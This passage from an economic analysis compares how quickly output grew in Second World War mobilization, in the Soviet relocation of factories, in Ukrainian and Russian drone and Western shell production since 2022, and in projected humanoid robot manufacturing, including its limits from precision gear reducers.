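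The same pattern appears across American manufacturing. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), Field finds clear benefits from learning between 1942 and 1943, but they were too small to offset the sharp fall in productivity the year before. In 1944 factories took on another round of major product changes, and the decline in productivity sped up again.

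In the wartime benchmark, learning is therefore a one-time productivity gain for each product a factory makes. At the four largest Liberty yards, output per hour rose 2.7-fold, or about 1.4 doublings, over the first 300 ships, and nearly all of the gain came in the first 200.

Learning has a more lasting effect when the product is a machine that makes machines. In the formula from the first section, capital grows each year by a factor of 1 + s × a − d, where a is the number of new machines that each machine makes in a year. If all output is reinvested and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, raising a from 0.5 to 1 shortens the doubling time of capital from about 25 months to 13. Capital would keep growing at the faster rate even if the industry learned nothing more. The same improvement in a tank factory would only double the number of tanks made per year.

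Learning would speed up replication only if it saved time on the machines. Much of the wartime saving was in workers' hours, which would do little for an industry without workers. The fall in the time each ship spent in the yard is a closer parallel, because it freed the slipways for the next ship. The improvement would also have to reach every kind of machine that the industry needs to copy itself. Designs would have to stay fairly stable, because some of the benefit of practice would be lost each time engineers replaced a machine with a better one. A new design would have to be good enough to make up for the months spent relearning how to build it.

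## The Soviet relocation of factories

Between 1940 and 1942 the Soviet Union more than tripled its arms output while losing much of its land, workforce and industry to the German invasion. Unlike the American shipyards, which kept adding equipment, Soviet industry was losing productive capital while it made more weapons.

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. By the end of September, German armies had advanced more than a thousand kilometres, captured Kiev, cut off Leningrad and approached Moscow (Barber and Harrison 2006, *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945*). Most of the figures below rest on the work of the economic historian Mark Harrison. His *Barbarossa* (1992) reports that from the first half of 1941 to the second, supplies of coal and electric power fell by a third, supplies of iron and steel by as much as half, and output of machine tools by two fifths.

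The losses continued in 1942. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, estimates that gross national product fell by 34 per cent from 1940 to 1942, and that the number of people working in industry fell from 13.8 million to 8.7 million. Nobody knows exactly how much of the population remained under Soviet control. Over the whole war the country lost at least a quarter of its physical assets, some of them after 1942.

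### Moving the plants east

The Soviet government had no plan for evacuating its factories. Military doctrine held that the army would stop any invader at the border, and Stalin's police had treated talk of retreat as treason. Arms plants were mainly in the exposed south and west, because it was cheaper to expand where production already existed.

According to Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2009), on the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, the mountains between European Russia and Siberia. On the third day he ordered the main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of the southern port of Mariupol, and set up a committee to organize the evacuation of industry from the war zone.

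Workers dismantled lathes, presses and other machines, loaded them onto railway wagons and in many cases travelled east as well. Coal mines, wheat fields and factory buildings could not be moved, and Stalin ordered the destruction of whatever had to stay behind.

More than 1,500 enterprises left by the end of 1941, and a smaller wave followed in 1942 when the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. The two waves filled about a million wagons. Nearly half of the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and central Asia.

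By a rough estimate, the evacuation involved up to one eighth of Soviet industrial assets. Arms production accounted for about 14 per cent of industrial output in 1940, so the railways moved roughly as much industry as the whole pre-war arms sector. The two groups of plants only partly overlapped, because the trains also carried steel mills and some arms plants were already in the east.

The timing of each move was a gamble, because leaving too early gave up weeks of production and leaving too late meant losing the factory. Wagons sent deep into Siberia could not return in time for the next load, but a shorter journey might leave the machines in the path of the German advance. The same railways also had to carry troops and ammunition in the other direction, and people looted some trains on the way.

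### Seven weeks for a tank factory

The tractor factory at Kharkov in Ukraine, which also made tanks, had one of the quickest recoveries on record. It left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, in late November or December. This is the time to the first deliveries, not to full production. A relocated factory may be able to finish its first few tanks from parts it brought with it, long before it can make new parts at the old rate.

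In a memoir that Harrison quotes, the manager Vasilii Emel'ianov recalls that Stalin sent him to Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, in the autumn of 1941 to restart tank production with evacuated equipment. The plant needed a large press to stamp turret parts. Workers had poured the concrete foundations but had not begun installing the press, a job that would have taken four to six months in peacetime. The managers set a target of 17 days and brought in camp beds and food so that the crew could work without the usual breaks. The press was running within a fortnight, about a tenth of the normal time. Emel'ianov had good reason to exaggerate, but a roughly tenfold speed-up is believable for a single machine that had priority for everyone's labour.

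Some other factories that were evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. The Urals and Siberia also lacked housing, food, electric power, railway links and suppliers of metal and components. Machine tools add little to output without these things, and providing them took labour and materials from an economy that was short of both.

National output fell while the factories were being moved. According to Harrison, the Soviet Union built more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 and barely more than 1,000 in the fourth. Monthly output of its main medium and heavy tanks fell from 540 to 400. In December the aircraft factories met 39 per cent of their target and the aircraft engine factories met 24 per cent. He attributes the fall largely to the number of plants in transit, although shortages of metal and power must have contributed.

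The recovery began early in 1942. Production of tanks of all kinds averaged about 800 a month in the second half of 1941 and more than 2,000 a month in 1942. Some of these tanks came from plants that had never moved, including civilian factories converted to war work, so the relocated plants do not account for the whole increase.

### Official and revised output figures

The Soviet government published indexes of wartime output in 1965. In *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, Harrison (1989) recalculated them and found that they badly understate the growth of arms production.

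| 1940 = 100 | Arms, official | Arms, revised | All industry, official | All industry, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 140 | 159 | 98 | 97 |
| 1942 | 186 | 317 | 77 | 89 |
| 1943 | 224 | 393 | 90 | 106 |
| 1944 | 251 | 435 | 104 | 120 |
| Doubling time, 1940–42 | 27 months | 14 months | none | none |
| Doubling time, 1940–44 | 3.0 years | 23 months | 71 years | 15 years |

Arms output took three years to double according to the official index, and less than two according to the revised one. Total industrial output fell and then recovered, so its doubling times mean little. The table includes them only to show how much its growth differed from that of arms output.

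The official index is flawed because of how statisticians priced new products. In principle they valued everything at 1926/27 prices, but a new product had no such price, so it entered the index at roughly its cost when production began. In peacetime new machines tended to be expensive, which made growth look too fast. During the war, improved weapons entered at much lower prices than the ones they replaced because factories were making them in very long runs, so the index counted a better tank as less output.

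Harrison also shows that the official index of engineering and metalworking output conflicts with his estimate of weapons output. Weapons made up about three fifths of the industry's output in 1940, or 60 points out of 100. He estimates that weapons output grew at least fourfold by 1944, which would bring those 60 points to at least 240. But the official index for the whole industry was only 158 that year, so civilian machinery output would have to be negative.

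The revised arms series is more robust than the revised total, which depends on arms' share of industrial output in 1940 because arms and civilian output moved in opposite directions. Harrison puts that share at 16.1 per cent. If it were 12 per cent, the index of total output for 1944 would be about 104, the same as the official figure. An earlier Western estimate by Raymond Powell put the 1944 total as low as 78, but Powell relied on the faulty official index for engineering.

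Harrison (1998) estimates that Soviet arms output, measured by value added, grew fivefold from 1940 to 1944, doubling about every 21 months. Over the first two years the doubling time was just under 13 months. Employment in arms factories rose only from 1.8 million to 2.9 million over the four years. On a logarithmic scale, the extra workers account for about 30 per cent of the growth and higher output per worker for 70 per cent. Longer hours explain some of the rise in output per worker, since the average industrial worker put in 22 per cent more hours in 1942 than in 1940. Harrison attributes much of the rest to more efficient use of the materials, labour and plant the country already had.

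### Soviet and German timing

Soviet arms production rose early and then levelled off, while German production kept climbing until 1944, according to the yearly figures in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000).

| Year | Soviet tanks | German tanks | Soviet combat aircraft | German combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2,800 | 2,200 | 8,300 | 6,600 |
| 1941 | 6,600 | 3,800 | 12,400 | 8,400 |
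| 1942 | 24,700 | 6,200 | 21,700 | 11,600 |
| 1943 | 24,000 | 10,700 | 29,900 | 19,300 |
| 1944 | 29,000 | 18,300 | 33,200 | 34,100 |
| Doubling time, 1940–42 | 8 months | 16 months | 17 months | 29 months |
| Doubling time, 1942–44 | 8.6 years | 15 months | 3.3 years | 15 months |

In 1942 Soviet factories built four times as many tanks as German factories and nearly twice as many combat aircraft, although the Soviet economy was by then only about two thirds the size of Germany's. In the last quarter of that year Soviet arms output was within 5 per cent of its wartime peak, 18 months before German output began to level off. The timing mattered because the fighting on the eastern front was evenly balanced from the autumn of 1941 to the summer of 1943, and Germany was losing the war by the time it caught up in aircraft.

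Harrison describes the build-ups with a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is arms output, t is time, k is the ceiling, a shifts the curve in time, and b, which is negative, sets how steep it is. The curve fits the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain well. The American curve is the steepest and the British the least steep. Output reaches half of its ceiling when a + bt is zero. With Harrison's estimates, this happens around the end of 1941 for the Soviet Union and in the late summer of 1942 for the United States. The curve fits Germany only if its output in 1944 was at the start of a climb to hundreds of times its level that year, which Harrison rightly dismisses as implausible.

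The reason the Soviet Union mobilized faster than Germany is less certain. Harrison infers, by ruling out other explanations, that production methods made the difference. The two countries had industrial, construction and transport workforces of similar size, but Soviet workers produced much less per head, perhaps 40 per cent as much in industry or even less. Agriculture employed three fifths of all Soviet workers, compared with a quarter in Germany. Both countries had invested heavily in arms before the war, and neither had realistic plans for mobilization. But during the 1930s the Soviet government had forced its arms factories to adopt standardized, interchangeable parts, despite resistance from engineers who preferred to keep improving each design. German officers wanted many specialized weapons and frequent changes. In January 1944 Germany was making 42 types of aircraft and 26 types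 of artillery, while the Soviet Union was making 18 and 5.

Harrison cites figures in which output per German arms worker fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, but the company audits that Budraß and colleagues studied show that the labour needed to build a Ju 88 bomber fell steeply over the same period. Mass production was evidently possible in at least part of German industry. Germany also kept adding machine tools even though this meant making fewer weapons. The Soviet Union, under much greater pressure, made almost the opposite choice in 1942.

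### How close the economy came to collapse

Soviet arms factories grew at the expense of nearly everything else. From 1940 to 1942, output fell by 60 per cent in civilian industry, 61 per cent in agriculture and 70 per cent in construction. The country built 31,600 tractors in 1940 and 1,100 in 1943, and on some farms women pulled the ploughs. Total consumption halved. Harrison thinks at least 2,000 civilians a day were dying prematurely in 1942, in addition to some 9,000 soldiers. Many of the civilians died of hunger in besieged Leningrad or in labour camps.

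This damage also threatened arms production, because tank factories need steel and power, and their workers need food. In the first ten days of January 1942, shell production fell to 20–30 per cent of the plan. Russia's economy had disintegrated under less pressure in the First World War, and Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, asks why the Soviet economy did not collapse too.

He answers with a model of individual choices. Each citizen can serve the war effort or look after himself by stealing food, deserting or preparing to make terms with the enemy. Serving is the better choice only if the country is likely to survive, which depends on how many others serve. A few thieves and deserters do not matter much, because they risk punishment and the supplies worth stealing soon run short. But past a certain number, defeat becomes so likely that everyone does better by giving up, and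 the war effort collapses. The invasion brought the country closer to that point by destroying output and making defeat more likely.

Harrison argues that three leaders kept the Soviet economy from collapsing. Stalin punished desertion and theft savagely and suppressed news of defeats. Hitler offered Russians almost nothing for changing sides, and German brutality in the occupied territories soon made that plain. Roosevelt sent supplies. Harrison's model shows how a shortage of goods can suddenly turn into a collapse, but it contains no measured quantities, and Harrison accepts that nobody can say how close the economy was to that point.

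Preparation before the war helped in ways the planners had only partly intended. The Soviet Union built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but many of those still in service in 1941 were unusable or soon lost. The experience of mass production helped more than the weapons did, and so did the state's control of the harvest, which it had established through forced collectivization that killed millions of people. In the First World War peasants had kept their grain and the cities had starved, but this time the government took the grain first and the peasants lived on what remained.

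Foreign aid, mostly American aid under the Lend-Lease programme, supplied about 5 per cent of Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. The Red Army fought mainly with Soviet-made weapons, but it came to depend on imported vehicles, communications equipment, fuel and food. The aid in 1942 was worth between 8 and 9 billion roubles at 1937 prices, compared with 11.7 billion roubles of wear on the country's capital that year. Aid on that scale can make a large difference to an economy that has stopped replacing what it uses up. Stalin told Nikita Khrushchev, later his successor, that the country would have lost the war without the aid.

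According to Harrison, gross investment in 1942 was zero, so the Soviet capital stock shrank as it wore out, even without counting what the Germans captured or destroyed. Arms output still tripled. Its doubling time of about a year therefore doesn't measure the growth of Soviet industry, whose capital stock was shrinking.

Relocation limited these losses but did not add to the country's stock of machines, and it could save each machine from a given advance only once. A factory that sent 100 machines east had at most 100 when it reopened, and it produced nothing during the move. Relocation could still be worth a great deal to a defender, since the alternative was to lose the machines, and the best-placed Soviet plants were back at work within two months.

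## Arms production since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has protected much of its drone production by scattering it among small workshops, whereas in 1941 Soviet managers saved factories from the German army by moving them out of Ukraine. Ukraine's drone output doubled about every ten months from 2023 to 2025, while American output of artillery shells has taken three years to double. Drone production suggests that today's states could repeat the mobilization of the 1940s, but shell production suggests otherwise, and much of the difference comes from what each weapon is made of.

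### Counting Ukrainian drones

| Year | Drones for state orders | Annual multiplier | All military drones | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | | no figure | |
| 2023 | 415,030 | 346 | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | 4.1 | 2.2 million | 2.8 |
| 2025 | no figure | | at least 4 million | 1.8 |
| 2026 | no figure | | 5–10 million (estimates) | 1.3–2.5 |

The figures for state orders come from a Ukrainian ministry, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025). They exclude drones that charities, city councils and army units ordered for themselves. The broader figures up to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026).

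The 346-fold jump in 2023 is mostly an artefact of the ministry's low count for 2022. *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW, puts the drone industry's sales in 2022 at 14.1 billion hryvnias. If the industry had made only 1,200 drones that year, each would have cost more than $300,000. Some of those sales may have been conventional aircraft, but the industry was clearly much larger than the ministry's count suggests.

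Sales also grew far more slowly than the number of drones. They reached 42.9 billion hryvnias in 2024, three times the 2022 figure, which is a doubling time of about 15 months without adjusting for inflation. The number of drones rose sharply because the industry turned to FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video headset. Just Security puts their price at $300 to $400. As with wartime aircraft, a simple count misses a change in size, though here the shift was towards smaller machines.

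Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ by a factor of two. The government planned to make 7 million drones, while independent analysts cited by TechRadar expected 5 or 6 million. In July, President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing drones at a rate of 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put production of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

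Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, published in October, reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. This is a rise of almost 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline, and it covers only one agency's purchases. Even so, it fits the higher estimates better than the lower ones, and output has probably about doubled again.

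### Workshops and imported parts

An FPV drone is little more than a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that keeps it level. People can assemble one on a kitchen table, and many did early in the war, with money from public appeals. OSW counts 41 new companies in the Ukrainian aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and another 107 in the first four months of 2025. The workshops are hard for Russia to bomb, but the variety of drones they make is a drawback. Ukraine's drone forces operate more than 250 models of uneven quality.

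Most of the difficult manufacturing for Ukraine's drones happens abroad. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian companies supply 70 per cent of the control radios their drone makers need, but only 25 per cent of the flight controllers for FPV drones and 14 per cent of the electric motors and thermal cameras. China is still a critical supplier, and it also sold Ukraine nearly 600,000 finished light drones in 2024. Chinese factories already made such parts in huge numbers for hobbyists, photographers and phone companies, so Ukraine could use that existing capacity to multiply its output without first building motor plants of its own.

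Ukraine's drone assembly plants have unused capacity. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year across more than 160 companies. The armed forces expected to receive 3 million in 2025, nearly 2.5 times the number in 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). A shortage of money is the most likely reason for the gap, since Ukraine depends on allies for about half of the $120 billion it wanted for its 2026 military plans.

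OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV drone strikes fail to destroy the target, and that jamming stopped up to three quarters of all drones on both sides in 2024. Some of the growth in drone output therefore only made up for better defences.

### Russian drones and the Yelabuga factory

Most totals for Russian drone production come from Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, and the Ukrainian General Staff puts the increase over 2025 at 3 million. That implies about 4 million in 2025, yet bne IntelliNews's *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* gives an estimate of only 2 million Russian drones of all kinds for that year. A Russian deputy defence minister said deliveries had more than doubled, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared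 to 2025* (2026). Annual multipliers of about two seem plausible, but the absolute numbers are uncertain by at least a factor of two.

The evidence is better for the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds at a plant in Yelabuga. The plant made 2,738 in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant*. By early 2026 it was reportedly making more than 5,500 a month. If all these figures count the same kind of drone, monthly output doubled about every seven months.

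Russia did build a large new drone factory at Yelabuga. In *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026) use satellite images to trace its growth from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116, with housing for about 20,000 workers. The factory's own products contributed hardly anything to that growth. Iran supplied the design, training and first components, China reportedly provided machine tools and parts, and North Korea reportedly recruited up to 12,000 workers. Like the American synthetic rubber plants, Yelabuga grew quickly because far larger industries supplied it.

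Later growth looks slower. Leaked documents in Vivdych (2026), *Russia's secret drone math*, describe a planned carbon-fibre plant that would raise output of Shahed-type drones 78 per cent by 2029. Switching to new models also interrupts production. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Russia cut its attack drone output while it reorganized its lines for two faster, jet-powered types.

### Artillery shells

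The standard artillery shell of NATO armies is 155 millimetres in diameter and weighs about 45 kilograms. Its production has followed a very different course from that of drones.

| Producer | Monthly rate at the start | Latest monthly rate | Target | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 155 mm | 14,000 (early 2022) | 36,000 (March 2026) | 100,000 by October 2025 | 3 years |
| European Union, 155 mm capacity | 25,000 (2022) | 167,000 (expected for end of 2025) | 167,000 by end of 2025 | 17 months |
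| Russia, shells, mortar rounds and rockets | 33,000 (2021) | 580,000 (2025) | none announced | 12 months |

The American rates come from an Inspector General's audit that Peck (2026) covers in *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*. To meet its target, the Army would have had to double output about every 15 months. Denain and Rivière's multiplier of 1.7 for American and European shells is also much higher than the American record, which works out at about 1.26 a year.

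The European row shows production capacity. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said it was 300,000 shells a year in 2022 and expected it to reach 2 million a year by the end of 2025. Actual output may well be lower. In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but they delivered only about half by the deadline.

Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russia made about 7 million rounds of all kinds in 2025, compared with 400,000 in 2021. This count includes mortar rounds, which are smaller and simpler, so it is not directly comparable with the Western rows. Russia had also kept large ammunition plants from Soviet times, and its government could order them to run around the clock.

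### Why shells grew more slowly

A shell maker forges a steel body under a heavy press and machines it precisely enough to survive being fired from a gun. Another plant fills the body with explosive. In the United States, a shortage of finished bodies held back the rest of production, according to auditors quoted in Army Times (2026). The Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in 2024 but two years later had not produced any bodies that met the specifications. Stars and Stripes (2026) attributes production difficulties there to a decision to adapt older equipment to newer work. The plant's three lines were meant to produce 30,000 bodies a month. Even if they had all worked, total American output would have been at most 66,000 shells a month, a third below the target.

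Other stages had their own shortages:

- **Explosives.** The United States closed its last TNT plant in the 1980s and came to rely on imports. The Army ordered a replacement, in Kentucky, only in November 2024.
- **Propellant.** The charge that fires the shell contains nitrocellulose, which manufacturers usually make from cotton fibre. European producers have bought much of that fibre from China.
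- **Filling.** The Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery ammunition complex in Iowa in August 2025, according to Chambers (2025), in *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*. That was two months before the deadline for 100,000 shells a month.
- **Guns.** Officials feared that the government's only plant for howitzer barrels could not keep up with demand, as Peck (2026) reports in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*.

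Only militaries buy shells, so a company that builds a forging line for a war may be left with an idle one when the war ends. In 1940 the American government addressed this fear by paying for most new plant itself. Companies today ask instead for contracts that run for many years, which governments have been slow to offer. In November 2026, US auditors found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

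Deliveries of a new 120 mm tank round have fallen further behind than those of shells. The contractor had delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds it owed for 2021 to 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*).

Drones also drew demand away from shells. Ukraine's security council describes FPV drones as a response to the shortage of artillery ammunition in 2023. The army could not get more shells, so it bought drones, whose makers could expand production. This made drone production grow faster and somewhat reduced the pressure to expand shell production. A drone carries far less explosive than a howitzer shell, but its pilot can steer it into a moving vehicle.

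### Interceptor missiles

Production of complex weapons grows even more slowly. The PAC-3 MSE is the newest interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system and can stop ballistic missiles. In January 2026 its maker, Lockheed Martin, agreed with the US government to raise annual production from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. Even on that schedule, output will take about four years to double. Each missile needs a radar seeker and a solid-fuel rocket motor, and few companies make either.

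Ukraine uses cheaper interceptor drones against slower targets. By early 2026 its companies were making up to 1,000 of them a day, according to Just Security, which is more than the number of interceptors Lockheed Martin makes in a year. In February the drones accounted for 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region. Powers mentions one model that costs less than $2,000. The drones cannot stop a ballistic missile, so Ukraine still needs Lockheed Martin's interceptors, whose production is growing slowly, but it can save them for targets that nothing else can hit.

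### How conditions differ from 1940

Idle workers are much scarcer now than before the Second World War. American unemployment was around 17 per cent at the end of the 1930s by one measure, and between 4 and 5 per cent in 2025. Russian unemployment has been below 3 per cent, which helps explain the use of North Korean workers at Yelabuga. Factory experience is rarer too. Manufacturing provided about a third of American non-farm jobs in 1940 and about a twelfth today.

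The share of national output that goes to arms leaves more room for growth, at least in rich countries at peace. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that military spending in 2024 was 3.4 per cent of national output in the United States, 7.1 per cent in Russia and 34 per cent in Ukraine. These figures overstate arms production because they include soldiers' pay, but they show how much further each country could go. Raising the American share to its wartime level of 42 per cent would take 3.6 doublings. Ukraine's share would reach 50 per cent after little more than half a doubling, and further growth would have to come from allies' money or cheaper designs.

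Civilian industry now makes cameras, radios, batteries and small computers by the hundred million, and weapon designers can use them almost unchanged. The civilian economy of 1940 made nothing so close to a finished weapon. But many of the factories are abroad, and a country that lost its supply of Chinese motors or batteries would have to replace it during a war, as the United States did with natural rubber.

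China made about 29 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 2023, measured by value added, and the United States made about 17 per cent. The gap is wider in the economist Richard Baldwin's figures for gross production, which include the value of bought-in parts, with China at 35 per cent and the United States at 12 per cent in 2020. China also makes and buys about a third of the world's machine tools, while Germany and Japan each make considerably more than the United States. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that the United States had nearly a third of world manufacturing in 1938. China is therefore the country best placed to repeat the American expansion of the 1940s, and both sides in the war in Ukraine already use goods made in its factories.

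### What full mobilization might add

Western governments have increased arms orders since 2022 without restricting civilian production. The closest American parallel is 1940 and 1941, before the government banned car production. Arms output grew faster in those years than it has since 2022, and the index of explosives and ammunition output tripled in 1941 alone.

The United States has the resources to increase shell output faster than it has. At $3,000 to $5,000 each, the 1.2 million shells a year that the Army wanted would cost $3.6 to $6 billion, or at most about 0.02 per cent of national output. A government that treated shells as urgently as Roosevelt's treated aircraft could pay for spare plants, accept some waste and give the plants' builders first claim on presses and engineers. It could probably have reached 100,000 shells a month by now.

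Money and priority would do less to get specialized plants built faster. Even the wartime magnesium programme took about two years to reach its peak output. If that precedent holds, a fully mobilized Western country might double its output of simple drones several times within two years, provided it could keep importing parts, but it would wait most of that time for much larger supplies of explosives or interceptors.

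Converting civilian factories would also free less capacity for the United States than it did in 1942, when the car factories were inside the country. A ban on new phones and laptops today would free some chips and batteries, but most of the idle assembly lines would be in Asia.

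## Making the first robots in converted factories

The first robots of a self-replicating industrial base would have to come from factories that people run today. Robot makers would be in roughly the same position as American aircraft companies in 1940, a small industry that could draw buildings, machine tools, metal and trained staff from a much larger economy. Robot output could therefore grow very fast, as bomber output did. This is the early stage of Binder's model, when nearly all growth comes from outside investment. It lasts until robots do most of the work in the motor plants, machine shops and mines as well as on the assembly line.

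In late 2026, fixed robot arms already helped make cars, electronics and other robots, while humanoids could do particular jobs but adapted poorly to new ones. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) covers a report that the hands of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, break and that its AI performs poorly outside the tasks it has learned.

### Robot output and demand shocks

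Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

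They distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The quadruped trend is more reliable because companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs, and demand for them is therefore almost unlimited. To judge how output might respond, they compare annual multipliers before and after six earlier shocks. The table's last column, below, divides the second multiplier by the first.

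| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

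They conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock multiplied the growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2. That range includes the three wartime weapons and the shells, but not drones or rubber, which started from almost nothing. The drone figure is puzzling because Ukraine's own output doubled about every ten months. A multiplier of 1.32 is closer to the growth of all kinds of drones.

Denain and Rivière apply the range by multiplying each robot's current annual multiplier by 1.4 and by 2.2. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, an annual multiplier of 2.3, so the results are 3.2 and 5.1, or doubling times of about seven and five months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get doubling times of 10 to 16 months. For humanoids, they assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months. Three years later,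 output would be between 10 and 30 million a year, a rise of 50- to 150-fold.

Wartime output grew that fast only where it started very small, as with the 309 tanks and 61 heavy bombers that American factories made in 1940. Output of all combat aircraft started higher, at about 3,000 that year, and rose 18-fold in three years. Comparing ratios misses this pattern because it predicts the highest growth after a shock for whatever was growing fastest before it, whereas wartime growth slowed as output became large. Thirty million humanoids a year by 2030 is too optimistic a reading of the wartime record, and Denain and Rivière themselves arrive at lower numbers once they consider factories and parts.

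### Building and retooling factories

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. On that basis, a company in China could build a robot factory in six to nine months at best, and a company in most Western countries would need at least two years. The wartime averages in the table below come from *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

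| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| **1940s United States, to full operation** | |
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months |
| Aircraft plant switching to another type | 28 months |
| Expansion of a working aircraft plant | 21 months |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Car engine factory converted to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| **Recent** | |
| New factory in China | 6–9 months at best, usually 10–12 |
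| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| US car plant retooled for a new vehicle | 6–10 months |

The recent times look much shorter partly because they are measured to an earlier milestone. Tesla's Shanghai plant, the best Chinese example, took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. New wartime aircraft plants took 18 months to produce their first acceptable aircraft, and another 13 to reach full operation. Ford's retooling of its Louisville plant is also an easy case, since the plant only switched from petrol vehicles to electric ones.

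Converting factories for war work saved less time than people often assume. Converting a car engine factory to make aircraft engines took about as long as building a new plant, because both had to wait for special machinery. Car companies also did much of their aircraft work in new buildings. Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet arranged for new engine plants before Pearl Harbor, partly because no company would give up its car lines unless its rivals did too. By June 1942 the industry was using about 66 per cent of its machine tools for war work, far more than the 10 or 15 per cent it had once thought possible. But only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled complete aircraft on a large scale, and Ford did so in a new plant, Willow Run.

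As new buildings went up, floor space in American aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 175 million at the end of 1943, doubling about every 13 months. This productive capital grew much faster than the country's stock of machine tools, but it came from construction companies and toolmakers outside the aircraft industry.

Floor space for making robots seems manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet. American airframe plants alone had that much in December 1943, up from less than 10 million four years earlier. However, the estimate assumes that a plant owned by the robot maker Agility will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year. The plant now makes at most 500 a year, and at that rate 10 million robots would need at least 1.4 billion square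 feet.

### The shortage of precision gears

The supply of parts limits production more tightly than the supply of buildings. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot's joints need reducers, sets of precision gears that trade speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière put world output of one kind, the planetary reducer, at about 3 million a year. Their typical humanoid uses six, so that output is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if humanoid makers get all of it. The supply of a second kind, used in joints such as elbows, sets the same limit.

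Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Suppliers currently make enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million, though these figures probably undercount actual production. Cameras and bearings are plentiful.

Reducer makers can expand, because their work needs accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on something like current plans, and they think a rise of 10- to 30-fold is plausible after a demand shock. Combining this with the time needed for factories, they give three levels for the annual rate of humanoid production at the end of 2030, again after a shock at the end of 2027:

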